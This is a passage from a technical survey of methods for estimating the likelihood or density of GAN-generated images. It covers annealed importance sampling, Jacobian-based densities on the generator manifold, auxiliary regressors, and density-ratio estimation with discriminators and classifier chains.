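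Wu and colleagues found a more convincing explanation by looking at the latent codes. For each real digit, they used annealed importance sampling to find codes that could have produced it, then passed these codes through the generator. The VAEs reproduced nearly every digit, but the GANs failed on some, including digits from the training set. GAN-10 turned many 2s into a 1, 4, 7, 8 or 9, while GAN-50 produced 2s in a somewhat different style. The GANs seem to have missed many variations within each digit, which leaves real images with those variations some distance from the manifold. When σ is small, even a modest distance lowers the log-likelihood by many nats.

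MNIST is a very simple dataset, but researchers have since applied annealed importance sampling to StyleGAN-XL, a far larger image generator.

### One curve for all noise widths

Raising a Gaussian density to the power β is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to widening the noise from σ to σ/√β. Each intermediate stage of an annealed run therefore also provides an estimate for wider noise. Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020) used this in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* to evaluate a model at all noise widths with about as much computation as one likelihood estimate.

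They plotted rate against distortion. The rate is the information needed to pick out suitable latent codes for an image, measured by the KL divergence from the distribution of those codes to the prior. The distortion is the average squared distance between the image and the generator's output. Narrower noise corresponds to a higher rate and lower distortion.

On MNIST, VAEs had lower distortion than GANs with the same generator architecture at medium and high rates, which agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues. At low rates, VAEs with large latent codes did worse than GANs. Huang and colleagues suggest that much of the latent space in these VAEs produces meaningless images, and that avoiding those images takes extra information. Which model appears better can therefore depend on σ.

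A likelihood computed with a large σ can favour blurry generators. When Huang and colleagues blurred the output of a VAE, its distortion at low rates fell, because a blurred image is on average closer to a randomly chosen real one.

They also tried a method that needs less computation, in which a neural network predicts a Gaussian distribution of suitable codes for each image. It worked fairly well for VAEs but gave no useful bound for GANs, and it wrongly ranked a GAN with 100 latent numbers below GANs with fewer. In a GAN, codes from widely separated regions can produce similar images, and a single Gaussian cannot cover all of those regions.

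### Training with noise and entropy

Instead of adding noise after training, Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, made it part of the model. Their PresGAN produces images of the form μ(z) + σε, where μ is the generator network, ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ is a set of noise widths, one for each pixel, which the model learns. The generator minimises

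GAN loss − λH

where H is the entropy of the noisy model, or minus the average log-density that it gives to its own samples. Entropy is low when a generator produces few kinds of image or squeezes its samples into a thin region, so the extra term discourages both.

The entropy is intractable, but training requires only its gradient. This can be computed from the gradient of the log-density with respect to x, which is the average of (μ(z) − x)/σ² over the codes that could have produced x. Dieng and colleagues sample these codes by starting from the one that did produce x and taking a few random steps. Reverse annealed runs depend on the same shortcut.

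A discriminator could recognise generated images by their noise alone, so Dieng and colleagues added the same noise to the real images. Learning σ was also difficult, because very wide noise made real and generated images indistinguishable, while with very narrow noise the entropy gradient overwhelmed the signal from the discriminator. They therefore kept σ between fixed limits (0.001 and 0.2 in the likelihood tests), so the noise still depends partly on the researchers' choice.

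The entropy term greatly increased variety. On StackedMNIST, the model produced about 418 of the 1,000 kinds of image without the term and nearly all of them with λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.5, the entropy term began to outweigh the fit to the data, and the number fell to 907.

To estimate the likelihood of a test image, Dieng and colleagues found the latent code that best explained it and drew 2,000 codes from a Gaussian centred there. They weighted each code to correct for drawing it from this Gaussian instead of the prior. The logarithm of this estimate is again, on average, a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The comparison included a VAE with the same generator architecture and a GAN with learned noise but no entropy term.

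| Model | MNIST test images, nats | CIFAR-10 test images, nats |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 3,408 | 1,666 |
| GAN with noise, no entropy term | 1,423 | 569 |
| PresGAN | 1,433 | 1,032 |

Higher values are better. The MNIST figures cannot be compared with those of Wu and colleagues because the images here are 32 × 32 pixels, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

On CIFAR-10, the entropy term closed about 42% of the gap between the GAN and the VAE. On MNIST, where the GAN produced all ten digits even without the term, it closed less than 1%. Dieng and colleagues conclude that mode collapse alone does not explain the lower likelihood of GANs. This fits the earlier finding that uneven proportions of digits lower the log-likelihood by at most a few nats, but neither result rules out that GANs miss variations within a digit.

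Part of the gap may also be measurement error. Dieng and colleagues noticed that the Gaussians they fitted to the latent codes were much too narrow for GANs, even after slight widening. Sampling from too narrow a region usually gives too low an estimate. This explanation is more plausible because a similar method failed in experiments by Huang and colleagues. Annealed importance sampling on the same models would show how much of the gap is real.

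### A bound from the training objective

In *Entropic GANs meet VAEs*, Balaji, Hassani and colleagues (2019) derive a likelihood bound from the objective of an entropic GAN. This objective is the transport cost that a Wasserstein GAN minimises, minus λ times the entropy of the plan for moving the probability. The entropy term favours plans that match each real image with many generated ones.

To obtain a likelihood, Balaji and colleagues assume that a latent code z produces an image y with a density proportional to exp(−ℓ(y, G(z))/λ), where ℓ is the cost of moving probability from G(z) to y. If the cost is half the squared distance, this is Gaussian observation noise with variance λ. They prove that

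average log-likelihood ≥ −(1/λ) × (entropic GAN objective) + constants

Training lowers the objective and so raises a lower bound on the likelihood, much as in a VAE. The corresponding bound for a single image y is

log p(y) ≥ −(average cost)/λ + H − (average of ‖z‖²)/2 + constants

The averages are over the latent codes that the plan matches with y, and H is the entropy of those codes. An image therefore scores well if the generator can come close to it, if many codes give a close match, and if those codes are common under the prior. The bound is exact when the matched codes follow the true posterior, and otherwise it is too low by the KL divergence between the two distributions.

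Balaji and colleagues could measure this error for linear generators and Gaussian data. It was at most 0.06 nats in up to 10 dimensions. For nonlinear generators, they compared the bound with the exact log-likelihood of the data under its true distribution. The bound was 1.6 nats lower in 5 dimensions and 14 nats lower in 64. These differences include both the looseness of the bound and any errors in the generator.

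For images, no exact value was available. On MNIST, the bound rose during training and then levelled off. Balaji and colleagues describe its final values as roughly in the range of models trained directly on likelihood, but the comparison means little because they left out the constants. If the cost is half the squared distance, the constants include −(D/2) log(2πλ), which is about −1,351 nats for 784 pixels and their λ of 5. That λ would also imply noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, so a sample from the assumed model would look like almost pure noise.

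The calculation also has a practical weakness. It draws codes from the prior and weights them using the trained discriminators, so it can fail like a Parzen window if none of the codes gives an output close to y. For ordinary GANs, which lack the entropy term, Balaji and colleagues suggest drawing several random codes and matching y with the one that gives the nearest output. The score then leaves out the entropy of the matched codes and depends mainly on the distance between y and that one output.

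### What the likelihood describes

Each of these numbers estimates or bounds the density of a generator with noise added, not of the generator alone. A sample from the noisy version of GAN-50 is a digit with faint grain over every pixel, including the blank border. Although PresGAN includes noise in training, Dieng and colleagues show the clean outputs μ(z) as samples. The distribution of these outputs has no density, so the reported likelihood does not apply to them. Making σ smaller does not help, because the density of any image off the manifold then falls towards zero.

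For the noisy model, −log p_σ(x) combines the information needed to choose a latent code with the information needed to correct the remaining error at each pixel, and σ determines how much a given error adds to the total. A low likelihood can therefore mean that an image is unusual or that the generator reproduces it poorly.

Comparing two images requires more accurate scores than comparing two models. An error of 10 nats hardly matters when the average scores of GAN-50 and VAE-50 differ by 364 nats. But if one image scores 5 nats higher than another, and each score is a lower bound that may be up to 10 nats too low, the image with the lower score may be more probable.

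## Computing densities from the Jacobian and training a regressor to predict them

An ordinary generator has no density in pixel space, but it can have one along the generator manifold, the surface of images it can produce. If a user knows the latent code behind a generated image, the Jacobian gives this density without added noise. Real images come without a latent code, so researchers have trained a second network on generated images to predict the density of any image. Its scores can look reasonable, but for images off the manifold, the training does not ensure that they correspond to a density.

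### Density along the manifold

The ordinary change-of-variables rule needs a square Jacobian, but a generator with d latent numbers and a larger number D of outputs has a Jacobian J with D rows and d columns. Each column describes how the image changes when one latent number increases. The generator therefore turns a tiny cube of latent codes into a tiny slanted box on the manifold, whose edges point along the columns. The box's d-dimensional volume is √det(JᵀJ) times that of the cube, so the log-density on the manifold is

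log p(x) = log p(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

When d equals D, this is the ordinary rule again.

For the parabola (z, z²) from the earlier section on missing likelihoods, J is the column (1, 2z), and det(JᵀJ) is 1 + 4z². At z = 0 the generator does not stretch the latent line, so the density equals the prior's, 0.399. At z = 1 the generator stretches the line by a factor of √5, so the density is the prior's, 0.242, divided by √5, or 0.108. These densities are per unit of length along the curve, and the density integrates to 1 over the whole curve.

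With many latent numbers, a QR decomposition is a convenient way to compute the determinant. It writes J as a product QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has zeros below its diagonal. The volume factor √det(JᵀJ) is the product of the absolute values of R's diagonal entries. The first absolute value is the length of J's first column, the second is the length of the part of the second column perpendicular to the first, and so on. For G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂), these are about 1.414 and 1.225, and their product, 1.732, is the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span. In practice, users add the logarithms of the absolute values, because a product of 100 of them could be too large or too small for a computer to store.

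Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020), in *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks*, derived the same density for generators built from ReLUs and similar units. Such a generator divides the latent space into regions and acts on each as a linear map plus a constant, so J does not change within a region. The formula is exact if the generator is injective, meaning that no two codes produce the same image.

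Balestriero and colleagues also trained a GAN on 25 separate clusters of points in a plane. The volume factor ranged from about 0.002 to 55 across regions. A continuous generator cannot jump between clusters, and this one could not stretch its output enough across the gaps to avoid producing points there. A generator's density is low where it stretches strongly, and some of its samples there may resemble nothing in the data.

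### Training the regressor

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, used the density formula to produce training labels:

1. Train a GAN on a dataset.
2. Draw many latent codes, generate an image from each, and compute the image's log-density from the code and the Jacobian.
3. Train a separate network, the auxiliary regressor, to predict the log-density from the image alone.

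The regressor in the third step takes any image of the right size, real or generated, and returns a score in one pass, without searching for a latent code.

They used DCGAN with 100 latent variables and a Gaussian prior, and trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels so that one model could score images from both datasets. Each Jacobian therefore had 3,072 rows and 100 columns. The regressor had the same architecture as the discriminator, without the final sigmoid, and was trained to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the computed log-density. A loss less sensitive to large errors gave similar results.

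### Which images scored highest

Krusinga and colleagues first compared the predicted log-densities of training and test images, and found histograms of nearly the same shape on both datasets. They also examined the lowest-scoring of 50,000 generated images, which were badly malformed. Similarly, when they tested StackGAN, which generates pictures of birds from captions, high-density birds looked typical and low-density ones looked strange.

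Among real images, the ranking was much less intuitive. The highest-scoring MNIST digits were all 1s, and the lowest-scoring had more loops. When the researchers left all the 1s out of the GAN's training data, the 1s in the test set still scored highest.

On CIFAR-10, the regressor gave high scores to images of small objects against simple backgrounds, often plain blue ones. Images of large objects with fine detail scored low, even within a single class such as aeroplanes or cars. When a model trained only on CIFAR-10 scored CIFAR-10 and MNIST images together, the top 1,024 were mostly MNIST digits, with a few very simple photographs.

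Krusinga and colleagues argue that the estimates are often accurate and that the true density is hard to interpret. Images of 1s are well aligned and similar to one another, so they occupy a small part of pixel space. For the model trained without 1s, they point to the black background, which places a 1 close to many other digits.

The second explanation does not follow from the density formula, because a generator that produces no 1s has no density at a 1, however close the other digits are. The high score must come from how the regressor extrapolates to images unlike those it trained on. It may still reflect a wider tendency for simple images to score highly. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images also score highest under Glow, a normalising flow that computes a density for every input without a regressor.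 The reasons are disputed, and a later section discusses them.

### Predicting the density of the latent code

To make the scores easier to interpret, Krusinga and colleagues trained another regressor. They labelled each generated image with log p(z), the log-density of its latent code, and left out the Jacobian term. The original is the pixel regressor, and the new one is the latent regressor.

| Test | Pixel regressor | Latent regressor |
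|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring MNIST digits | All 1s | A mixture of digits |
| Highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images | Small objects, simple backgrounds | Large, clearly defined objects |
| Lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images | Large objects, fine detail | Unusual scenes, such as a car with its bonnet open or an aeroplane in a green sky |
| Top 1,024 images from both datasets, after training on CIFAR-10 | Mostly MNIST digits | All from CIFAR-10 |

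The latent regressor's ranking matches intuition much better, but the two versions differ in more than their labels. For the latent regressor, the researchers also changed the GAN's training by adding a network trained to recover z from the generated image. This encourages the generator to produce visibly different images for different codes.

The new labels also carry much less information. With a standard Gaussian prior and 100 latent numbers,

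log p(z) = −‖z‖²/2 − 91.9

so the label depends only on the code's distance from the origin. The squared distance averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, which gives the labels a standard deviation of about 7 nats for any dataset. The Jacobian term can vary far more. If the generator halves its stretching in all 100 directions, the log-density rises by 69 nats. The latent regressor's scores for MNIST digits were indeed much more tightly clustered than the pixel regressor's. Krusinga and colleagues had expected this because the digits are fairly uniform, but the narrow range of the labels would produce the same effect with varied data.

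A more basic difficulty is that the density of a latent code depends on how the designer sets up the latent space. Suppose the designer replaces each Gaussian latent number with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and has the generator begin by converting the percentiles back. The generator then produces the same images with the same frequencies, but every latent code has a density of 1, so all the labels are equal. The Jacobian formula still gives the same densities as before. At the lowest point of the parabola, for example, the new generator stretches the latent line by a factor of 2.51, so the density is 1/2.51, which is again 0.399.

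The latent regressor may therefore rank images usefully, but its scores describe one arrangement of the latent space rather than the distribution of images. It was also extrapolating when it succeeded in the last row of the table, since the generated images it was trained on included no MNIST digits.

### Density per unit of surface

The Jacobian formula gives probability per unit of the manifold's own volume, not per unit of pixel space. If every pixel value doubles, the log-density on a 100-dimensional manifold falls by 100 × log 2, or 69 nats, while a log-density over all 3,072 pixel values falls by 2,129 nats. A score from the Jacobian formula is therefore not comparable to the bits per dimension of a flow or an autoregressive model.

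Comparing two GANs by this score is also risky. If one has 100 latent numbers and the other has 50, their densities have different units, just as density per square metre and density per metre do. Even if both have the same number, they measure density on different surfaces. Caterini, Pleiss and colleagues (2021), in *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning*, warn about this for models that use the same formula, but expect comparisons between nearly identical models to be reasonable.

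Comparisons between two generated images from the same GAN are more reliable. With narrow observation noise of width σ, the noisy model's density at a point on the manifold is approximately the surface density divided by (√(2π)σ)^(D−d). This divisor is the same everywhere on the manifold, so the ratio between the densities at two points is approximately preserved. For the parabola with σ = 0.01, densities of 0.399 and 0.108 become about 15.9 and 4.3. The approximation requires the noise to be narrow compared with the manifold's bends and with the generator's stretching in every direction. Trained generators often violate the stretching condition.

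### Repeated codes and flattened directions

Krusinga and colleagues computed each label using only the code that produced the image. If other codes produce the same image, the label leaves out their contributions and is too low. For generated samples this error is usually small, because the generator is most likely to have used the code that contributes most. If two codes contribute 99% and 1% of the density, the label misses 99% of it only one time in a hundred.

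Flattened directions, in which a change in the latent code barely changes the image, are a greater problem. In *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models*, Feiszli (2017) measured them in two variational autoencoders trained on MNIST with 100 latent dimensions. He averaged the Jacobian's singular values over 1,000 training images and found none of significant size beyond the 14th. The other 86 directions still count in the determinant. If the generator stretches each of them by a factor of 0.0001 at one image and 0.00001 at another, the formula gives the second image a log-density 198 nats higher, although no viewer could see the difference.

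GANs may use more of their latent directions than these autoencoders, but their Jacobians can also be nearly singular. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, the logarithm of JᵀJ's condition number ranged from about 12 to 20 across the latent codes of a GAN trained on MNIST. If these are natural logarithms, the generator stretched one direction 400 to 22,000 times as much as another. The condition number also varied between otherwise identical training runs, so two GANs trained the same way could give quite different log-densities.

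Flattening may partly explain why 1s score so highly. A 1 varies mainly in slant and thickness, so there may be more latent directions with little effect near a 1 than near an 8. If the singular values for ten directions shrink from 0.1 to 0.001, the log-density rises by 46 nats. Feiszli's measurements offer some support, since the singular values fell off at different rates around digits of different classes. Added noise would limit this effect. With σ = 0.01, shrinking a singular value from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the surface log-density by 2.3 nats but the noisy model's by less than 0.01.

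Feiszli dealt with this by multiplying only the singular values above a threshold. He used the result to detect memorisation. The density dropped sharply between neighbouring training images in an autoencoder trained on only 100 digits, but not in one trained on all 60,000.

Later papers also discard small singular values. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) treats those in part of StyleGAN2 as noise, and *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) leaves out zero values when it uses the same volume term as a diagnostic. However, if discarding values leaves 12 directions at one image and 14 at another, the two densities have different units. Keeping the same number of directions at every image avoids this mismatch, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

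### Images off the manifold

All the regressor's labels belong to points on the generator manifold, so they do not determine what it should predict elsewhere. Real images almost never lie exactly on the manifold. For the parabola, two simple regressors fit every label. One computes the density from the first coordinate alone, taking it as z, and the other from the second coordinate alone, taking it as z². At (0, 4), which lies off the curve, the first predicts 0.399 and the second 0.013. Neither is correct, because the generator cannot produce this point.

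The same ambiguity arises for an image regressor, but in thousands of dimensions. Its architecture and training will favour some extensions over others, so its predictions near the manifold may be sensible. The labels don't support its predictions further away, such as those for unusual photographs or images from another dataset.

The matching histograms of training and test images do not test this. Both sets come from the same source and are new to the regressor, which trained only on generated images, so even the average brightness of an image would have nearly the same histogram on both. A difference would have been a sign of memorisation, so the match is some evidence against that. Krusinga and colleagues also take the match as evidence that the GAN omits no kinds of image, but an omitted kind would appear in both sets and affect both histograms equally. Their model trained without 1s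 shows that scores can look normal for digits the generator never learned.

The malformed samples are better evidence because they lie on the manifold, where the labels apply, and the regressor found them among 50,000 images. They also fit the result of Balestriero and colleagues, since a generator that stretches the gaps between kinds of image would give low density to the malformed images in those gaps. But this evidence supports only the ranking of generated images.

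Two further checks would be more informative. The first would compare predicted and computed log-densities on newly generated images to measure the regressor's error on the manifold. The second would move generated images off the manifold by known amounts and test whether the score falls. A useful density for real images should fall with distance from the manifold, as the noisy model's does.

### Encoders and inversion

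With a latent code for a real image, a user could apply the Jacobian formula without a regressor. One way to find the code is to train an encoder, a network E that maps images to codes, together with the GAN. Two groups independently proposed this design. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016) called it BiGAN in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, and Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016) called it ALI in *Adversarially Learned Inference*.

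The discriminator in this design receives either a real image x with its code E(x), or a latent code z with the generated image G(z), and is trained to distinguish the two kinds of pair. If E(x) is not a code that produces x, a perfect discriminator can recognise the pair. The encoder and the generator can prevent this only by inverting each other, and Donahue and colleagues proved that they do so at the optimum. In their experiments, the two networks were approximate inverses but rarely exact ones. ALI's encoder can also include randomness, but Dumoulin and colleagues found that it tended to become deterministic when the generator was. *ALICE* (2017) points out that the ALI objective does not always determine which codes belong with which images.

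Donahue and colleagues compared BiGAN with a simpler encoder that learns to predict z from generated images alone. Like the auxiliary regressor, this encoder is trained without real images, which they expected to hurt its performance. On MNIST, nearest-neighbour classification was correct 97.44% of the time with the simpler encoder's features and 97.39% with BiGAN's. After further training to classify objects in photographs, the simpler encoder reached a mean average precision of 57.1, and BiGAN reached 58.9. These tests measured how useful the features were, not how accurate the latent codes were, but the modest gap on photographs suggests that the lack of real training images matters more when the generator fits the data less well.

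GAN inversion needs no encoder because it searches directly for the code z that minimises the distance between G(z) and the image. This search can be slow and can stop at a poor solution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), using inversion to find abnormal inputs assumes that normal inputs have a code that reproduces them closely and abnormal ones do not.

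Both routes give the density at the reconstruction, G(z), and not at the image itself. The points on the parabola nearest to (0, 4) have z = ±1.87 and a density of 0.018, but they are 1.94 units away from it. An odd image can thus receive a high density if its closest reconstruction is a typical one.

In *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (2018), Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues also accounted for an image's distance from the manifold. Their model has an encoder and a generator, trained with two discriminators and a penalty for poor reconstructions. To score an image, they treat the manifold as flat around the reconstruction and multiply two densities. The first is the Jacobian density along the manifold. The second describes how far real images usually lie from the manifold, and is estimated from a histogram of distances in the training data. The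 product is a density in pixel space, so it resembles a noisy model whose noise has been fitted to the data. Computing the Jacobian took about 20 milliseconds for one image, or 0.55 milliseconds per image in a batch.

The method assumes that movements along the manifold and away from it are independent and that the Jacobian has full rank. The distance from the manifold can also outweigh everything else, because the second density contains that distance raised to the power −(D − d). With 1,000 directions off the manifold, a 1% larger distance lowers the log-density by about 10 nats before the histogram's contribution.

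### Models designed for a density on a surface

Later researchers used the Jacobian formula in training. An injective flow has an encoder and maps a short latent code to an image through layers that guarantee different codes give different images. Caterini and colleagues trained such flows with up to nearly 3,000 outputs by raising the surface density of the reconstructions while penalising the distance between each image and its reconstruction. They estimated the gradient of the volume term from products of the Jacobian with random vectors, which takes less computation than the determinant.

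They also showed why training should include the term. An earlier method learned the surface first and then the density on it. On data spread along a circle, it found the circle but put the wrong density on it, because its map stretched the latent line most where the density should have been highest.

Sorrenson, Draxler and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows*, replaced the special layers with ordinary networks and kept training time to at most about twice that of a plain autoencoder. They also found another fault in the objective, which lets a model raise its likelihood by bending the surface so that the reconstructions crowd together, even with a penalty on reconstruction error. They corrected it by evaluating the encoder's derivatives at the original image instead of its reconstruction. *Learning Geometry and Topology via Multi-Chart Flows* (2025)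 also warns that a model with poor reconstructions can learn a poor distribution even when its log-likelihoods seem good.

Sorrenson and colleagues knew of no architecture that could represent arbitrary surfaces and compute the exact density efficiently. Others have restricted the surfaces they model. In *Injective flows for star-like manifolds*, Negri, Aellen and Roth (2024) compute the determinant exactly, as efficiently as an ordinary flow, for surfaces that each ray from a central point meets once. *Random Projection Flows for Efficient Manifold Density Estimation* (2025) uses a random projection to reduce the data's dimension, which gives a simple formula for the volume term. *Marginal Flow* (2025) uses a different construction that gives an exact density by design, and its tests include surfaces learned from MNIST digits and photographs of faces.

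The work closest to GANs is *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025). It adversarially trains several generators, each for a part of the surface, and penalises their Jacobians so that the density cannot become extremely high or low. This aims to prevent the flattened directions during training instead of discarding singular values afterwards.

Researchers now use the Jacobian of a trained GAN mainly to control sampling. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes polarity sampling, which uses the volume term to favour either high-density or low-density regions of a trained generator. This method needs no regressor, because every sample comes with its latent code, but it assumes that the manifold approximates the data well. It can also take a lot of computation, since *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) notes that finding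 many rare samples requires a large stock of generated images with their Jacobians already computed. *JIVE* (2026) perturbs samples along the directions of greatest stretching to make them more varied, and does not compute a density.

It is hard to measure how well any of these models fits the surface of real images. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) says it is still unclear how networks fit such surfaces in practice, because artificial test surfaces are too simple and the geometry of real datasets is unknown. It provides adapted low-dimensional datasets, sampled densely and regularly, on which researchers can estimate curvature and volume directly.

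## Getting a density from the discriminator

A discriminator can score any image, real or generated, without searching for latent codes. An ideal discriminator's score shows how common an image is among real data relative to generated data. Converting this ratio into a density requires the density of one of the two distributions, and an ordinary GAN provides neither.

### The density ratio

The optimal discriminator is D* = p_data/(p_data + p_g), as derived in the section on training. Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives p_data/p_g, so

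p_data(x) = p_g(x) × D*(x) / (1 − D*(x))

In the earlier two-outcome example, the generator produces A with probability 0.8, and the optimal discriminator gives A a value of 0.385. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.385/0.615, or 0.5, which is the probability of A in the real data. If the discriminator applies the sigmoid function to a score s, D/(1 − D) equals e^s, so s is the logarithm of the density ratio.

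When the numbers of real and generated examples are unequal, Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan multiply D/(1 − D) by (1 − π)/π, where π is the fraction of examples that are real. With three generated samples for every real one, this factor is 3. The optimal discriminator then gives A a value of about 0.172, and 3 × 0.172/0.828 is about 0.62, which matches the correct ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 up to rounding.

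A Wasserstein critic does not estimate this ratio. If A and B are one unit apart, the optimal critic scores B one unit higher than A, and if they are ten units apart, ten units higher. The difference between their log density ratios is log 4, or about 1.39, in both cases. Gradient penalties also distort estimates of the ratio, because they restrict how steeply the score can change.

### Why the ratio is not enough

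The formula for p_data contains p_g, which is unknown. At equilibrium the two densities are equal and D is 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator carries no information about either density. For example, if a GAN perfectly imitates a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, its optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for both heads and tails.

For most image generators, p_g does not exist in pixel space. A perfect discriminator then outputs 1 for a real image, which makes the ratio infinite. The generator has zero density at that image, so the formula becomes zero times infinity.

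The ratio also contains no information about volume. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that applying any invertible map to the data leaves the ratio unchanged, because the Jacobian terms cancel. For example, dividing every pixel value by 256 multiplies both densities by 256 once per dimension, but their ratio stays the same. The units of the density must therefore come from p_g.

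The missing density also limits training. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan consider minimising the KL divergence between p_data and the product of p_g and an estimated ratio. This works for fitting the ratio, because the term containing log p_g does not depend on the ratio. Training the generator this way would require computing that term, which is impossible with an implicit model.

A generator with a computable density, such as the flows that Grover and colleagues trained adversarially, would supply the missing term. The discriminator could then correct the flow's density, if its estimate of the ratio was accurate.

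### The density-chasm problem

In practice, discriminators are often poor estimators of the ratio. GAN training may update the discriminator only once before the generator changes again, so the discriminator may not be close to its optimum. Further training would not necessarily help, because a discriminator can classify almost perfectly without estimating the ratio well. Suppose the correct output for a real image is 0.999999 and the discriminator gives 0.99. Its loss on that image is only about 0.01 nats higher than it should be, but its log density ratio is 4.6 instead of 13.8. The estimated density is therefore about 10,000 times too low.

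In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this failure the density-chasm problem. They demonstrated it with two Gaussians centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other a million times narrower. Their classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the ratio exactly. They searched a grid for the parameter's best value, which ruled out poor optimisation as the cause. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far from correct, and the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

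*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) uses Gaussians in 10 dimensions to illustrate why the density ratio is harder to estimate when the two distributions differ more. The classification loss becomes flatter around its minimum, so a wide range of ratios fits the samples almost equally well.

Rhodes and colleagues found that estimates were often severely inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. This is only a rough guide, since the divergence in their one-dimensional example was about 13 nats. The divergence for a GAN can be far larger than either figure. On CIFAR-10, the flow that Grover and colleagues trained adversarially scored about 5 bits per dimension worse than the same flow trained by maximum likelihood. The divergence from the data to the adversarial model must be at least this difference, or about 10,600 nats per image.

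To avoid the problem, Rhodes and colleagues divided the comparison into smaller steps. They mixed samples from the two distributions in gradually changing proportions, which produced a chain of intermediate datasets. They then trained classifiers to distinguish each dataset from the next and multiplied the estimated ratios:

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_(m−1)/p_m)

The intermediate densities cancel, so nobody needs to know them. In the one-dimensional example, this method was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. In a test with correlated Gaussians, it was accurate at divergences of up to 80 nats in 320 dimensions.

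One weakness is that each classifier is trained on only its own part of the chain, but all of them must then score the same input. A classifier for the noisy end, for example, has to score clean images. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, which they attribute to the classifiers sharing most of their parameters, but they call for further study.

### Comparing data with a known density

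A chain of classifiers between real and generated images would still give only the ratio of their densities. Replacing the generator with a reference distribution whose density has a formula makes it possible to calculate the data density from the ratio. For example, if the reference is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1, so an ideal classifier output of 0.8 at some point means the data density there is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

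Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced this method, called noise-contrastive estimation, in 2010. The resulting density integrates to 1 without an explicit constraint if the data are unlimited and the classifier is flexible enough. With finite data it may not, so the normalisation needs checking.

Rhodes and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with three reference distributions, each fitted to the data in advance. They calculated the likelihood directly from the classifier's normalisation and also estimated it more conservatively using annealed sampling. All figures are in bits per dimension, and lower is better.

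| Reference | Reference alone | One classifier, direct | One classifier, conservative | Chain of classifiers, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Normalising flow | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The Gaussian copula combines a separate distribution for each pixel with Gaussian correlations. With this reference, the direct figure suggests that one classifier improved the density, but the conservative figure suggests that the classifier made it worse. Relying on a classifier's own normalisation can therefore hide a failure.

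The chain improved on the Gaussian reference by roughly 360 nats per image. The flow gave the best likelihood, but the chain improved on the flow alone by only 0.03 bits per dimension. Accuracy also depended on how the researchers built the intermediate datasets. With the copula, mixing images directly in pixel space instead of in the copula's latent space raised the conservative figure from 1.23 to 1.33.

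*CINDES* (Dai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish real data from points drawn uniformly from a box that contains the data. If the box has volume V and the classifier's score before the sigmoid is f(x), the estimated density is exp(f(x))/V. To normalise it, a user can average the estimate over many random points in the box, multiply by V and divide the density by the result.

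Dai and colleagues proved that the error can shrink quickly if the density is a product of factors that each involve only a few variables. The grouping of variables does not have to be specified in advance. On 12,000 points from a mixture of six Gaussians in a plane, the average absolute error in the density was 0.048, compared with 0.132 for a normalising flow.

The proof assumes that the true density stays between two positive bounds throughout the box. This assumption fits photographs poorly, because nearly all points in pixel space look like noise. A uniform reference is also about as far from CIFAR-10 images as the adversarially trained flow was, so a single classifier would have the same density chasm problem. The simulations used far fewer variables than an image has, with at most four output variables.

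Dasgupta, Murgoitio-Esandi and colleagues (2025), in *Time-dependent density estimation using binary classifiers*, start from a Gaussian and move to the data in small steps. They pair each Gaussian sample x₀ with a random real example x₁ and form

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

for times t between 0 and 1. One network serves every step. It receives an input and a time and learns to distinguish samples from neighbouring times. For a step of length Δ, the classifier's output is σ(f(x, t)Δ), where σ is the sigmoid function. The factor Δ brings the output close to 1/2 when the two times are very close, as it should be. The log-density is then

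log p_data(x) = log p_Gaussian(x) + the sum of f(x, t)Δ over all steps

The input x stays fixed during this calculation, so a computer can evaluate all the steps in parallel. A continuous normalising flow instead has to follow a path through the data space to find a density.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested density estimation and sampling in 2 to 20 dimensions. Their method recovered separate rings and crescents from 200 points, but its samples fitted less well when the data lay close to part of a sphere in nine dimensions. For images, they applied it to 1,000 features from a pretrained network. The resulting density is over features rather than images, and several images could share the same features.

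### The discriminator as an energy-based model

These methods train a classifier against a fixed reference. Another approach keeps the adversarial game but changes it so that the discriminator itself learns a density. An energy-based model exponentiates an unbounded score f(x) and divides by a normalising constant Z:

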